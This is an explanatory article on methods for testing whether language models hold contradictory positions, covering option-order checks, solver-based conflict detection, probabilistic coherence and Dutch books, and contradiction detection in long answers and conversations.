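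The order of the options often has only a small effect on a model's answer, but there are exceptions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports an average preference of 2.1 percentage points for the first option in its initial questions, but in one later yes-or-no test GPT-5 mini favoured the last option by 23.3 points. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that order mostly decides between the few options a model already ranks highest, but *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that it can also lead models to choose a clearly worse option.

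The usual remedy is to vary the order of the options and average the results, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) explains that the average can hide a preference for one position. A model that always picks the first option will answer yes in the five samples that list "yes" first and no in the five that list it last. Its totals will be 5 and 5, the same as for the station. Comparing the results for each order shows that the split comes from the order of the options and not from random variation.

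Reversing the order matters most on contested questions, which have no answer key. In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) used policy disputes that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations open. Each question puts two stances at opposite ends of a five-point scale, so one answer cannot support both, and the midpoint expresses indifference. Neither stance naturally comes first, so Nikolaev presented them in both orders. A model that answers 2 in one order should answer 4 in the other, and if it answers 2 both times, it has supported each stance once.

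Nikolaev found that large and small models agreed with one another to a remarkable degree on the issues where they took a stance. But they rarely declared themselves neutral and were often incoherent, which suggests that they often pick a side without having a settled view. An answer that changes with the order of the options is evidence of this instability, but it doesn't show that the model holds two opposed stances.

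### Misread replies

Hedged answers may account for more apparent conflicts than coding errors. For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), two people examined 30 cases in which a model's political stance seemed to change with the type of prompt. They found that three of the 90 stance labels were coding errors and 22 were for answers that expressed only weak agreement or disagreement.

Error rates also depend on the material. When Huang's models stated their decisions in free text, two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the codes and never assigned opposite decisions. The three judge models in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) also agreed well overall. On a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.91 for one kind of prompt and 0.82 for the other, but it fell to 0.60 for one kind when the topic was Russia and Ukraine. A tester should therefore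 measure coding errors separately for each topic.

### Counting pairs, not answers

Repeated samples make the result for each pair more precise, but they don't add new pairs. Suppose 12 of 100 pairs give a double acceptance in all ten samples and the other 88 never do. A tester who treats these as 1,000 independent results will report a rate of 12 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 14. That interval is much too narrow for estimating the rate among similar claims in general.

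A bootstrap over pairs gives a better interval. The tester draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all of each pair's samples, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the rates form the interval, which here runs from roughly 6 to 19 per cent. If several pairs concern the same bridge, the tester should draw them as a group. Huang followed this principle in a study that made 1.35 million calls to models but based its intervals on at most 18 dilemmas.

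### When to call a conflict stable

A workable rule uses four versions of each question, with ten samples of each:

1. the original question;
2. a checked rewording of the claim;
3. "Is this statement false?", where "no" accepts the claim;
4. a free-text question, with a person reading the replies.

In the first three versions, half the samples list the options in reverse order. The tester calls the conflict stable if the model accepts each claim in at least 32 of its 40 samples, including at least six of the ten in every version, and the conflict appears with both option orders. The tester can stop as soon as a pair fails in one version. If the conflict appears in only some versions, the tester should report it as dependent on wording or format.

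The table compares this rule with two that need less computation, using 500 pairs. In 10 of the pairs, the stable contradictions, the model accepts both claims 90 per cent of the time. In another 50, its answers are unstable but lean towards yes, and it accepts each claim 70 per cent of the time. It always answers the other 440 coherently. The figures cover only sampling error because they are based on the assumption that wording and order make no difference.

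| Rule | Answers needed per pair | Stable contradictions found (of 10) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes to each claim | 2 | 8.1 | 24.5 |
| At least 8 yeses of 10 to each, in one version | 20 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| The four-version rule | up to 80 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

A false positive may lead a developer to retrain a model to remove a contradictory position it never had, or an auditor to publish an unfair criticism. A false negative leaves users exposed to a conflict they will keep encountering. Requiring 36 acceptances out of 40 would remove nearly all the false positives but find only about four of the ten stable contradictions. That threshold may suit an auditor who plans to publish a criticism. For a chatbot that advises on medicine doses, missing a conflict is the worse mistake, so the developer should use a lower threshold. The developer should also investigate the unsettled pairs,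 because users can receive incompatible answers from those too.

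## Checking larger sets of claims together

A model can pass every test described so far and still have an incoherent position. Suppose it reliably accepts three claims about a town:

- All licensed taxis here are electric.
- Cab 12 is a licensed taxi here.
- Cab 12 is not electric.

Suppose the model also rejects the negation of each claim, so comparing its answers on each claim and its negation reveals no conflict. As with the three answers about whether the bridge opened in 1898 or 1899, any two of these claims can be true together, but they can't all be true, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

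Checking every group of three by hand soon becomes impractical. A list of 200 claims contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Some conflicts appear only when four or more claims are considered together.

### Finding a conflict with a solver

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, is a program that checks whether each claim in a set can be labeled true or false in a way that meets every condition on a list.

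1. Collect the model's verdicts, preferably ones that have stayed the same across samples and rewordings. A withheld answer adds no condition.
2. State the logical links between the claims. Here the link is that if all licensed taxis are electric and cab 12 is a licensed taxi, then cab 12 is electric.
3. Encode both. Let A stand for "All licensed taxis here are electric", L for "Cab 12 is a licensed taxi here" and E for "Cab 12 is electric". The verdicts become A, L and not-E, and the link becomes "not-A or not-L or E". Under classical rules, a denial goes in as a negation.
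4. Run the solver. Of the eight ways to make A, L and E true or false, only one fits the verdicts, and the link excludes it. The solver reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable.
5. Extract a smallest conflicting subset, so that a person can see what clashes with what.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to a series of related answers. The program adds the answers one at a time and reruns the solver after each. When an answer causes a conflict, the program gets an "unsat core" from the solver, which is a group of conditions that conflict on their own.

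A core may include claims that play no part in the conflict. To trim it, the tester removes each condition in turn and reruns the solver, restoring the condition only if the conflict disappears. The remaining set is minimal, meaning that removing any one condition would make it satisfiable. Another conflict may still involve fewer claims, so it helps to repeat the trimming in several orders.

Free software does most of this checking. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists several Python packages, including PySAT for true-or-false conditions and Z3, which also handles arithmetic. With Z3, the tester doesn't need to write a separate link stating that 1898 is earlier than 1905.

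### How much would have to change?

The number of conflicts is a poor measure of how incoherent a position is. Suppose the model asserts that all licensed taxis here are electric, but also that cabs 12 to 21 are licensed taxis and none of them is electric. Each of the ten cabs creates a separate conflict with the general claim. Withdrawing that one claim would resolve all ten, whereas ten conflicts that share no claims would take ten withdrawals to resolve.

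Weighted MaxSAT measures the smallest change to a model's verdicts that would make them consistent. Plain MaxSAT looks for the combination of true and false claims that satisfies as many conditions as possible. In the weighted version, the tester makes the links between claims compulsory and gives each verdict a weight, and the solver finds the set of verdicts with the lowest total weight that can be given up to restore consistency. Suppose each verdict's weight is the number of samples, out of 40, in which the model gave it. If the model accepted the general claim about taxis in 33 samples, the claim about cab 12's licence in 40 and the claim that cab 12 is not electric in 38, the solver gives up the general claim because it has the lowest weight.

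If every verdict has a weight of 1 and the links are true, the model has given at least as many wrong answers as the smallest number of verdicts that must change to satisfy all the links. This is because correcting every wrong answer would make the position match the facts, which satisfy all the links. The earlier calculation, in which 20 conflicting pairs proved at least 20 mistakes, is the simplest case.

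The repair that changes the least may not be the right one. For example, every licensed taxi in the town may be electric, and the model may be wrong about all ten cabs. Weights based on repeated samples measure how consistently the model gives an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true.

Early systems used weighted MaxSAT to repair answers as well as to test them. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, stored a model's answers in a separate memory and changed those that clashed. ConCoRD, introduced by Eric Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, used a second model to judge whether pairs of answers supported or contradicted each other. Links between pairs can't represent the taxi conflict. Consistent output from such a system is also weak evidence that the language model inside it is consistent, because parts outside the model enforce the consistency.

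### Who certifies the links?

A solver doesn't check whether the links are true. A false link can make it report conflicts where the model made no mistake, and a missing link can make it overlook real ones. The taxi link holds by logic alone, but many useful links depend on facts. Suppose the model asserts that cab 12 has an exhaust pipe, and the tester adds the link that electric taxis have no exhaust pipes. Some taxis sold as electric carry a small petrol engine to recharge the battery, so the link may be false rather than the model's claim.

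The tester should therefore ask the model about each factual link in a new conversation. If the model accepts the link, the conflict lies within its own position. If it rejects the link, the tester has found a disagreement about the facts and should not report an incoherent position. If the model rejects a purely logical link, its position is still out of bounds under the rules the tester has announced, and the tester should report that the model failed to draw the inference. The tester can't rely on the model to confirm every link, because its acceptance of a link is only one more verdict, and the tester needs some rules of logic to connect that verdict to the others.

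In large tests, language models often write the links between claims too. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had GPT-4o write sets of related questions and used a further model call to reject sets that lacked the intended relationship. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) includes a prompt for judging directly whether a group of statements is consistent. Another prompt, used as a baseline, is an instruction to look for pairs of contradictory facts. A model that followed it literally would miss the taxi conflict.

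If each of 50 links between claims has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is. A person should read the claims and links in every minimal conflict, which is manageable because such sets are usually small, but this won't reveal missing links. The safest approach is to choose claims whose links follow from how the tester constructed them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked about ranges of stock returns, so the relations between the questions followed from arithmetic. Claims about dates, sizes and rankings would work the same way.

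### Probabilities that cannot all be right

A tester can also ask how probable each claim is. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. For n claims that cannot all be true, the limit is:

P(claim 1) + … + P(claim n) ≤ n − 1

In every possible situation, at least one of the n claims is false, so at most n − 1 are true. The sum of the claims' probabilities is the average number of true claims, with each situation weighted by its probability, so it can't exceed n − 1 either.

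The probabilities of the three taxi claims can sum to at most 2. If the model gives each claim a probability of 0.9, the sum is 2.7 and the probabilities are incoherent. If it gives each 0.6, the sum is 1.8 and they are coherent, even though the model rates each claim as more likely true than false. A tester who counts any probability above 0.5 as a yes would still record three conflicting assertions.

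The limit also shows that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises, but no larger. If "All licensed taxis here are electric" and "Cab 12 is a licensed taxi here" each have a probability of 0.9, "Cab 12 is not electric" can have a probability of at most 0.2, so "Cab 12 is electric" must have one of at least 0.8.

### The preface paradox

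In the preface paradox, an author writes a guidebook containing 300 factual claims, checks each one carefully, and admits in the preface that at least one is bound to be wrong. Each statement seems reasonable, but the 300 claims and the admission cannot all be true.

The author's probabilities can be coherent. If each of the 300 claims has a probability of 0.99 and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95. The 301 probabilities sum to 297.95, below the limit of 300. In general, n claims that cannot all be true can each have a probability of up to 1 − 1/n, unless other links between them lower the limit.

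| Number of claims in the conflict | Highest probability they can all have |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Suppose a reasonable speaker asserts a claim whenever its probability is at least 0.9. Such a speaker may assert ten or more claims that cannot all be true, but should never assert a conflicting set of nine or fewer. The guidebook's author is still in an out-of-bounds position and has made a mistake somewhere, as the author admits in the preface. But the author would be unreasonable to assert that everything in the book is true, because the probability of that is only 5 per cent. Philosophers who think assertion requires knowledge, not just a high probability, may reply that the author should have hedged.

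A tester should report how many claims each minimal conflict contains, meaning a set of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one is removed. A conflict between three claims that the model states without reservation is hard to excuse, but one that needs 150 claims may reflect small doubts about many of them. The tester should also report the answer format, because forcing a yes or no lowers the confidence needed to assert a claim to about 0.5.

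### Betting against a forecaster

Incoherent probabilities would expose anyone who bet on them to a certain loss. Suppose the model gives each taxi claim a probability of 0.9, and the tester treats this as a price of 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. Someone who sells one ticket on each claim collects £2.70. At most two of the claims are true, so the seller pays out no more than £2 and makes at least 70p. If each probability were 0.6, the seller would collect £1.80 and could lose 20p. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

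This is useful for forecasts, because a tester can find incoherence years before anyone knows the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for such conflicts in tasks where people cannot easily judge the answers. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

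Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters with ten checks on negations, conjunctions, conditional probabilities and other relationships. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a simulated market. If p is the forecast for a claim and q the forecast for its negation, the score is:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If two forecasts should sum to 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

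OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of questions based on news articles. It failed the conjunction check on 24 and 23 per cent, respectively. The negation check requires an exact sum, while the conjunction check accepts any probability within a range, so the lower rates don't show that the model handled "and" better than "not".

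More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. With the negation check alone, it was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, so a single check can mislead. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can also satisfy the negation check without any relevant knowledge by answering 50 per cent to every question. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one check, its results on that check improved, but its accuracy and its results on other checks did not reliably improve.

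### Newer results on forecasts

Separate checks can miss conflicts that involve many forecasts at once. A Dutch book test detects these conflicts, but as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, it gives only a yes-or-no result, because a bettor can increase the profit without limit by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar solve this by capping the total stake at 1 and calculating the largest guaranteed profit. For the taxi claims at 0.9, this is about 0.23 (70p on three £1 tickets, divided by three). This is also the smallest amount by which each probability would have to be lowered to make the set coherent.

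In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.40 to a small fall in a share price, 0.38 to a small rise, and 0.82 to one or the other. Any two of these figures are consistent, but all three together are not, because the first two should add up to the third and their sum is only 0.78.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about share prices in late 2025, putting each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, though ranking the models by accuracy gave a similar order (a correlation of 0.91). Adding questions about pairs of shares increased incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because adding a question can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

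Other recent results look better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Those checks cover fewer relationships than Andrews and Sarkar's. A good score can also reflect overconfidence. A forecaster that gives one outcome a probability of 1 and all others 0 is perfectly coherent, even if that outcome is absurd. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) concludes that the apparent gains in coherence from larger models are partly due to this kind of overconfidence.

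Training a model to forecast doesn't reliably make it coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced a small model's overall violation score by 15 per cent but raised its violation score on negations by 46 per cent.

It is easy to make a model's forecasts coherent afterwards, but this may not improve the forecast a user asked for. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.4 and 0.6. If the claim turns out to be true, the total squared error falls from 0.74 to 0.72, but the error on the claim itself rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set always reduces the total squared error, but it can make any single forecast worse.

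Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to improve both consistency and accuracy. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and had it forecast groups of related questions. They then trained a smaller model to read each group's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and produce new forecasts. This reduced consistency violations by 82 to 90 per cent and the forecasting error by 9.3 per cent. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but reduced the error by only 2.8 per cent. When the smaller model saw the forecasts without the reasoning, the error fell by 2.7 per cent, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took the links between questions as given, so their method doesn't show how to certify those links.

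### Do models inherit conflicts from many authors?

A model might accept all three taxi claims because it learned from people who disagreed. Suppose three writers have these views.

| | Are all licensed taxis here electric? | Is cab 12 a licensed taxi here? | Is cab 12 electric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

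The majority view is inconsistent even though each writer is consistent. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces the study of such cases to Kornhauser and Sager's "doctrinal paradox" and Pettit's "discursive dilemma", which List and Pettit developed into a theorem about the limits of combining judgements. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) suggests that language models similarly combine the views in their training text one sentence at a time.

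To test the idea, the researchers trained 120 small models from scratch on an artificial language that could express only rankings, such as which of two tennis players is taller. Groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors wrote the training texts. Each author had a consistent ranking, but the rankings differed between authors. The researchers then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and took the probability the model gave each word as its degree of belief.

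When more than two-thirds of the authors had expressed a view on a sentence, the model's degree of belief was close to the share of authors who accepted it. The average squared difference was between 0.010 and 0.024, though it reached 0.197 for some sentences on which no author had expressed a view. Some models violated up to a fifth of the constraints that rule out circular rankings. Models tended to have more violations when their authors' combined views also had more (correlation 0.54).

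These results support the hypothesis for the artificial models, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. The test for violations is also stricter than probability theory. It requires the two lowest of three conflicting degrees of belief to sum to no more than 1, so 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 fail, although probability theory allows all three to sum to 2.

The hypothesis can explain the guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar found only if writers leave some of their views unstated, as many of the simulated authors did. If every writer has a consistent view on every claim, the shares of writers who accept the claims are always coherent as probabilities, because each share is the chance that a writer picked at random accepts that claim. In the taxi example, two-thirds of the writers accept each of the three conflicting claims, so the shares sum to 2, the highest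 coherent total. The conflict appears only when someone turns the shares into yes-or-no verdicts. The hypothesis also can't explain why a model accepts both a claim and its negation, because a majority of consistent writers never accepts both.

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, a 2023 follow-up, reported that the degrees of belief for a sentence and its negation summed to about 1, while some models violated more than 15 per cent of the ranking constraints. These results appear to fit the predicted pattern of coherent pairs and conflicts in larger sets, but the sums would be about 1 in almost any trained model, because the method takes both degrees of belief from the same blank, where "taller" and "shorter" are the only sensible options.

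Both studies found that models became more consistent after training on texts they had written, in which they drew conclusions from claims they already rated as likely. In one group of models in the 2022 study, violations fell from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. Further training on the original texts did not produce a similar improvement. The models had evidently learned patterns of inference that they did not use in their first answers.

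The researchers' group, DebateLab@KIT, says in its web summary *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* that the experiments confirmed the hypothesis for large language models. But the 2022 paper leaves open whether the result carries over to models trained on natural language.

Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by training two otherwise identical models on ordinary English about invented towns. One would learn from writers who disagree as Ann, Ben and Cara do. The other's training text would differ only in Cara's answer about whether cab 12 is electric. This change would keep Cara's views consistent and make the majority view consistent too. If the hypothesis is right, only the first model should accept the three conflicting claims. Researchers could also ask that model to answer as Ann, which should remove the conflict if it comes from mixing the writers'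 views.

For existing models with public training data, researchers could count how often the training texts accept or reject each claim, then use those counts to predict which sets of claims the model will give conflicting answers about before questioning it. If conflicts are just as common on subjects where the texts agree, disagreement between authors is not their main cause.

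## Finding contradictions in long answers and conversations

Users rarely ask a model about both a claim and its negation. They are more likely to see a contradiction in the model's ordinary writing, such as a town guide that dates a bridge to 1898 on page one and 1899 on page six. The tester did not write the claims in such a text, so the first step is to identify them.

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
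2. Replace pronouns with names, and phrases such as "last year" with dates.
3. Note who made each claim and under what conditions.
4. Choose the pairs worth comparing.
5. Classify each pair as entailment (one claim follows from the other), contradiction or neutral.
6. Have a person read both passages behind every apparent contradiction.

Suppose that in 2026 a model writes of the bridge, "It carried trams until the council scrapped them in 1935. If the grant comes through, it will close for repairs next year." The list should include these claims:

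- The bridge carried trams.
- The council scrapped the trams in 1935.
- If the council gets the grant, the bridge will close for repairs in 2027.

If the third claim loses its condition, it will seem to conflict with a later statement that the grant fell through and the bridge will stay open. Hedges, quotations and role play need the same coding rules here as in answers to direct questions.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts claims from a conversation turn by turn, including what a sentence takes for granted. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it extracts one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew. When the researchers hid the earlier conversation from the extraction step, accuracy at spotting turns with unsupported claims fell from 81.7 to 77.2 per cent. People don't fully agree on what a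 text claims. After three trained annotators edited the same automatic lists, their versions had an average overlap of 0.86, where 1 means identical.

The entailment label helps avoid counting the same conflict more than once. If the guide gives 1898 five times and 1899 once, five pairs of claims conflict, but merging the claims that entail each other leaves one conflict.

### Choosing which claims to compare

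A long conversation can contain 200 claims, which makes 19,900 pairs to compare. The conversations that Lewis and colleagues' annotators labelled averaged 3.9 claims per turn, and at that rate a model would reach 200 claims in about 51 turns. A person checking one pair a minute would need about 330 hours. Software that used 150 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per pair would use about 3 million tokens. That is affordable, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of consistent pairs would produce almost 200 false alarms for someone to read.

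Grouping claims by topic reduces the number of pairs to compare. If the 200 claims fall into 20 topics of ten claims each, only 900 pairs remain. Alternatively, a search program can retrieve the ten claims most similar to each claim, which leaves at most 2,000 comparisons. Both methods can miss conflicts between claims that don't look related. "The bridge opened in 1898" conflicts with "Until the First World War, people could cross the river only by ferry", but a search based on wording may not match them, and grouping by topic may put the second under "boats". Neither method helps with the conflict about electric taxis, which appears only when three claims are considered together.

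Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, measured how many contradictions models miss when they rely on retrieval instead of the whole conversation. The test has 161 draft messages, 38 of which contradict something the recipient said earlier in a conversation of several hundred turns. Google's Gemini caught 76 per cent of the contradictions when given only search results and 92 per cent when given the whole transcript. Claude and GPT-4o caught at least 92 per cent with search results alone, leaving less room for improvement.

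The test also includes consistent drafts that resemble contradictions. Claude wrongly flagged 50 per cent of these when it saw only the few earlier turns relevant to the draft, 26 per cent with search results, and 8 per cent with the whole transcript. Two statements can look more contradictory in isolation than in context, so the person checking a flagged pair should read the surrounding text. GPT-4o's false alarms on these drafts, however, rose from 43 to 63 per cent when it saw the whole transcript.

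GPT-4o's high detection rate also overstates how well it finds contradictions. With search results, it flagged 97 per cent of the contradictions but pointed to the right earlier statement in only 55 per cent of them. It flagged 71 per cent of the contradictory drafts without seeing any of the conversation, apparently because of how they were worded. A detector should therefore have to quote both statements it flags as conflicting. Panda's sample is small, and he works for a company that sells a system for this task. That system rarely raised a false alarm but caught only 42 per cent of the contradictions.

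Each step misses some conflicts, and the losses compound. Suppose extraction finds 90 per cent of claims, and therefore both halves of 81 per cent of conflicts. If the search then pairs up 85 per cent of those and the classifier recognises 87 per cent of the pairs it is given, the whole process finds about 60 per cent of the conflicts (0.81 × 0.85 × 0.87). The tester can measure the actual rate by planting known conflicts in copies of the text, including some whose two halves share no words. If the text is short enough for a model to read in one go, it makes sense to have a model read it all first and then use the list of claims for a second search.

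### Keeping a record of a conversation

In a conversation, people concede points, suppose things for the sake of argument and take back what they said. In *Fallacies* (1970), the logician Charles Hamblin described a way to track this by giving each party a commitment store, a running record of what that party has asserted, conceded and withdrawn. A commitment is something a speaker becomes answerable for by publicly asserting or denying a claim. Douglas Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something inferred from what a speaker says and does, and attributes the second view to Hamblin. On that view, a tester can keep a commitment store for a model using only the transcript.

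In the example below, each turn consists of a remark by the user and the model's reply.

| Turn | What happens | Change to the model's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks when the bridge opened, and the model says 1898. | Add the assertion that it opened in 1898. |
| 2 | The user asks whether the bridge ever carried trams, and the model says no. | Add the denial that it carried trams. |
| 3 | The user says that a 1910 map shows a tram line across the bridge, and the model agrees that it does. | Add the concession that the map shows a line. |
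| 4 | The user asks the model to suppose that the council built the line. The model says that the bridge would have needed strengthening. | Add only the conditional: if the council built the line, the bridge needed strengthening. |
| 5 | The user asks why the road is so wide. The model says that the council widened it in 1935, after trams stopped crossing the bridge. | Add the assertions that the council widened the road in 1935 and that the bridge had carried trams. |
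| 6 | The user points out the conflict, and the model takes back its answer from turn 2. | Move the denial to a list of withdrawn claims. |

The conflict arises at turn 5, when the model takes for granted something it denied at turn 2. The concession at turn 3 causes no conflict, because the map may show a line the council planned but never built. A checker that recorded the supposition at turn 4 as an assertion would report a conflict one turn too early.

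After turn 6 the model's current position is coherent again, but the tester should keep a record of the withdrawn denial and its turn number, because the user had conflicting answers until then. If the model had repeated at turn 6 that trams crossed the bridge without withdrawing the denial, the denial would still be part of its position. When a model withdraws a claim, the tester should also remove from its current position anything inferred from that claim, unless the model asserted it separately.

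Some changes need no retraction. Panda distinguishes contradictions from "supersession" and "coexistence". In supersession, a later fact replaces an earlier one, as when the council raises a toll. In coexistence, both statements are true in different respects, as when a bridge is closed to lorries but open to cars. A checker can recognise these cases from the dates and conditions in the record.

In one of Hamblin's systems, both parties could keep withdrawing commitments forever. Similarly, a model that retracts whatever the user challenges could end every conversation with a coherent record. The tester should therefore count conflicts at each turn and report retractions separately. These counts don't show whether the model had good reason to retract.

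Lewis and colleagues' system keeps a similar running list. They tested it on conversations in which one party contradicts itself. DeepSeek-V3 found 61 per cent of the contradictions when given the full conversation and the list, and 34 per cent without the list. GPT-5 found about 86 per cent either way. The list leaves out claims that the system classifies as false or unsupported. A coherence test should include such claims, because a later statement can contradict a false claim as easily as a true one.

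### How well detectors work

In an early study, *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had four models write short encyclopedic descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text again and asked it for another sentence on the same point. In one example, ChatGPT first wrote that a computer scientist was born in 1955 and then, given the same opening, that he was born in 1960. The correct year was 1957. The researchers found that the new sentence contradicted the original for 15.7 per cent of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7 per cent of ChatGPT's and 22.9 per cent of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

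The second sentence in each pair was never part of the description, so these figures measure how much a model's answers vary when it writes the same passage twice. They don't show that a sixth of the sentences contradicted something else in the description. Mündler and colleagues say that finding conflicts between different places in a text remained to be done. When ChatGPT checked its own pairs of sentences for conflicts, 84.2 per cent of the pairs it flagged really conflicted (its precision), and it flagged 83.2 per cent of the pairs that really conflicted (its recall).

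Later studies look for conflicts within a conversation or document. Lewis and colleagues used 250 conversations that contain a contradiction and 250 that don't. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports results on ContraDoc, a dataset where each contradictory document has one sentence that conflicts with the rest. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested detectors on legal documents, including a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labeling sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

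| Text | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | GPT-5, reading the whole conversation | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| Conversations | GPT-5, checking extracted claims without the conversation | 69.1% | 15.2% |
| ContraDoc documents | GPT-4o | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Single legal documents | NLI classifier | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| Single legal documents | Language model | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Single legal documents | Both combined | 89.5% | 89.5% |
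| Pairs of legal documents | Both combined | 66.1% | 76.5% |

The two GPT-5 results show how much context a list of claims can lose. Lewis and colleagues give the example of "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city". Taken alone, these claims could be about two different brothers, but in the conversation they are clearly about one. Giving each person and place an identifier during extraction would prevent some of these losses.

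The precision figures will be much lower on ordinary text, because contradictions there are rarer. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 consistent conversations, or 8 per cent. If only 20 of 1,000 conversations contained a contradiction, it would find about 17 of them but also flag about 78 of the others, so its precision would be 18 per cent. Lewis and colleagues deliberately included conversations likely to contain contradictions in their sample, but their annotators found that only eight of 888 claims contradicted the conversation or its reference text.

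Tests with planted contradictions can also overstate how well a model finds contradictions. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) inserted obvious contradictions into long stories, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued to find them as the stories got longer. But when the researchers inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements, the model reported six as the type of contradiction being tested and 13 more as other kinds of error, often a change of style caused by the insertion. The researchers note that the result does not show how well the model finds subtle contradictions that arise naturally.

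*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) examines naturally occurring contradictions. Its system searched English Wikipedia for anything that conflicted with 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44 of the facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23. The system was also meant to help reviewers check its results, for example by explaining how two people with the same name differed. More than half of the inconsistencies in the paper's larger dataset were numerical, and 42 per cent of the numerical ones were off by exactly one, often in a year. A checker that treats 1898 and 1899 as close enough would miss such conflicts.

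### Conflicts that have a consistent reading

A person reading a flagged pair may also be too quick to call it a contradiction. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday". Both can be true if Cassie buys coffee for her colleagues as part of her job.

For NLI, Chan and colleagues prompt the model to answer "contradiction" if the second statement is "most likely false" given the first. This is a much weaker condition than the rules for positions require, since two claims can be unlikely to be true together without being incompatible. A pair with this label may therefore conflict, but the tester still has to show that the claims can't both be true.

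The researchers wanted contentious cases and chose 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common of the labels given by 100 people. On average, 62 people chose it, and no pair received it from everyone. In one pair, one statement is that the American football semifinals "are set" and the other is that the organisers could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people called this a contradiction, but the organisers might have fixed the dates and agreed to keep them confidential.

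Thirteen models then tried to reconcile such pairs by adding one sentence of explanation. An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the first statement and the two together made the second likely to be true. One of the models, Gemma-4-31B, was used separately to judge the explanations for the 195 pairs it had classified as contradictory. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 62.6 per cent of these pairs with reasoning and 62.1 per cent without. The smallest Qwen3.5 model without reasoning had the lowest rate, 11.3 per cent.

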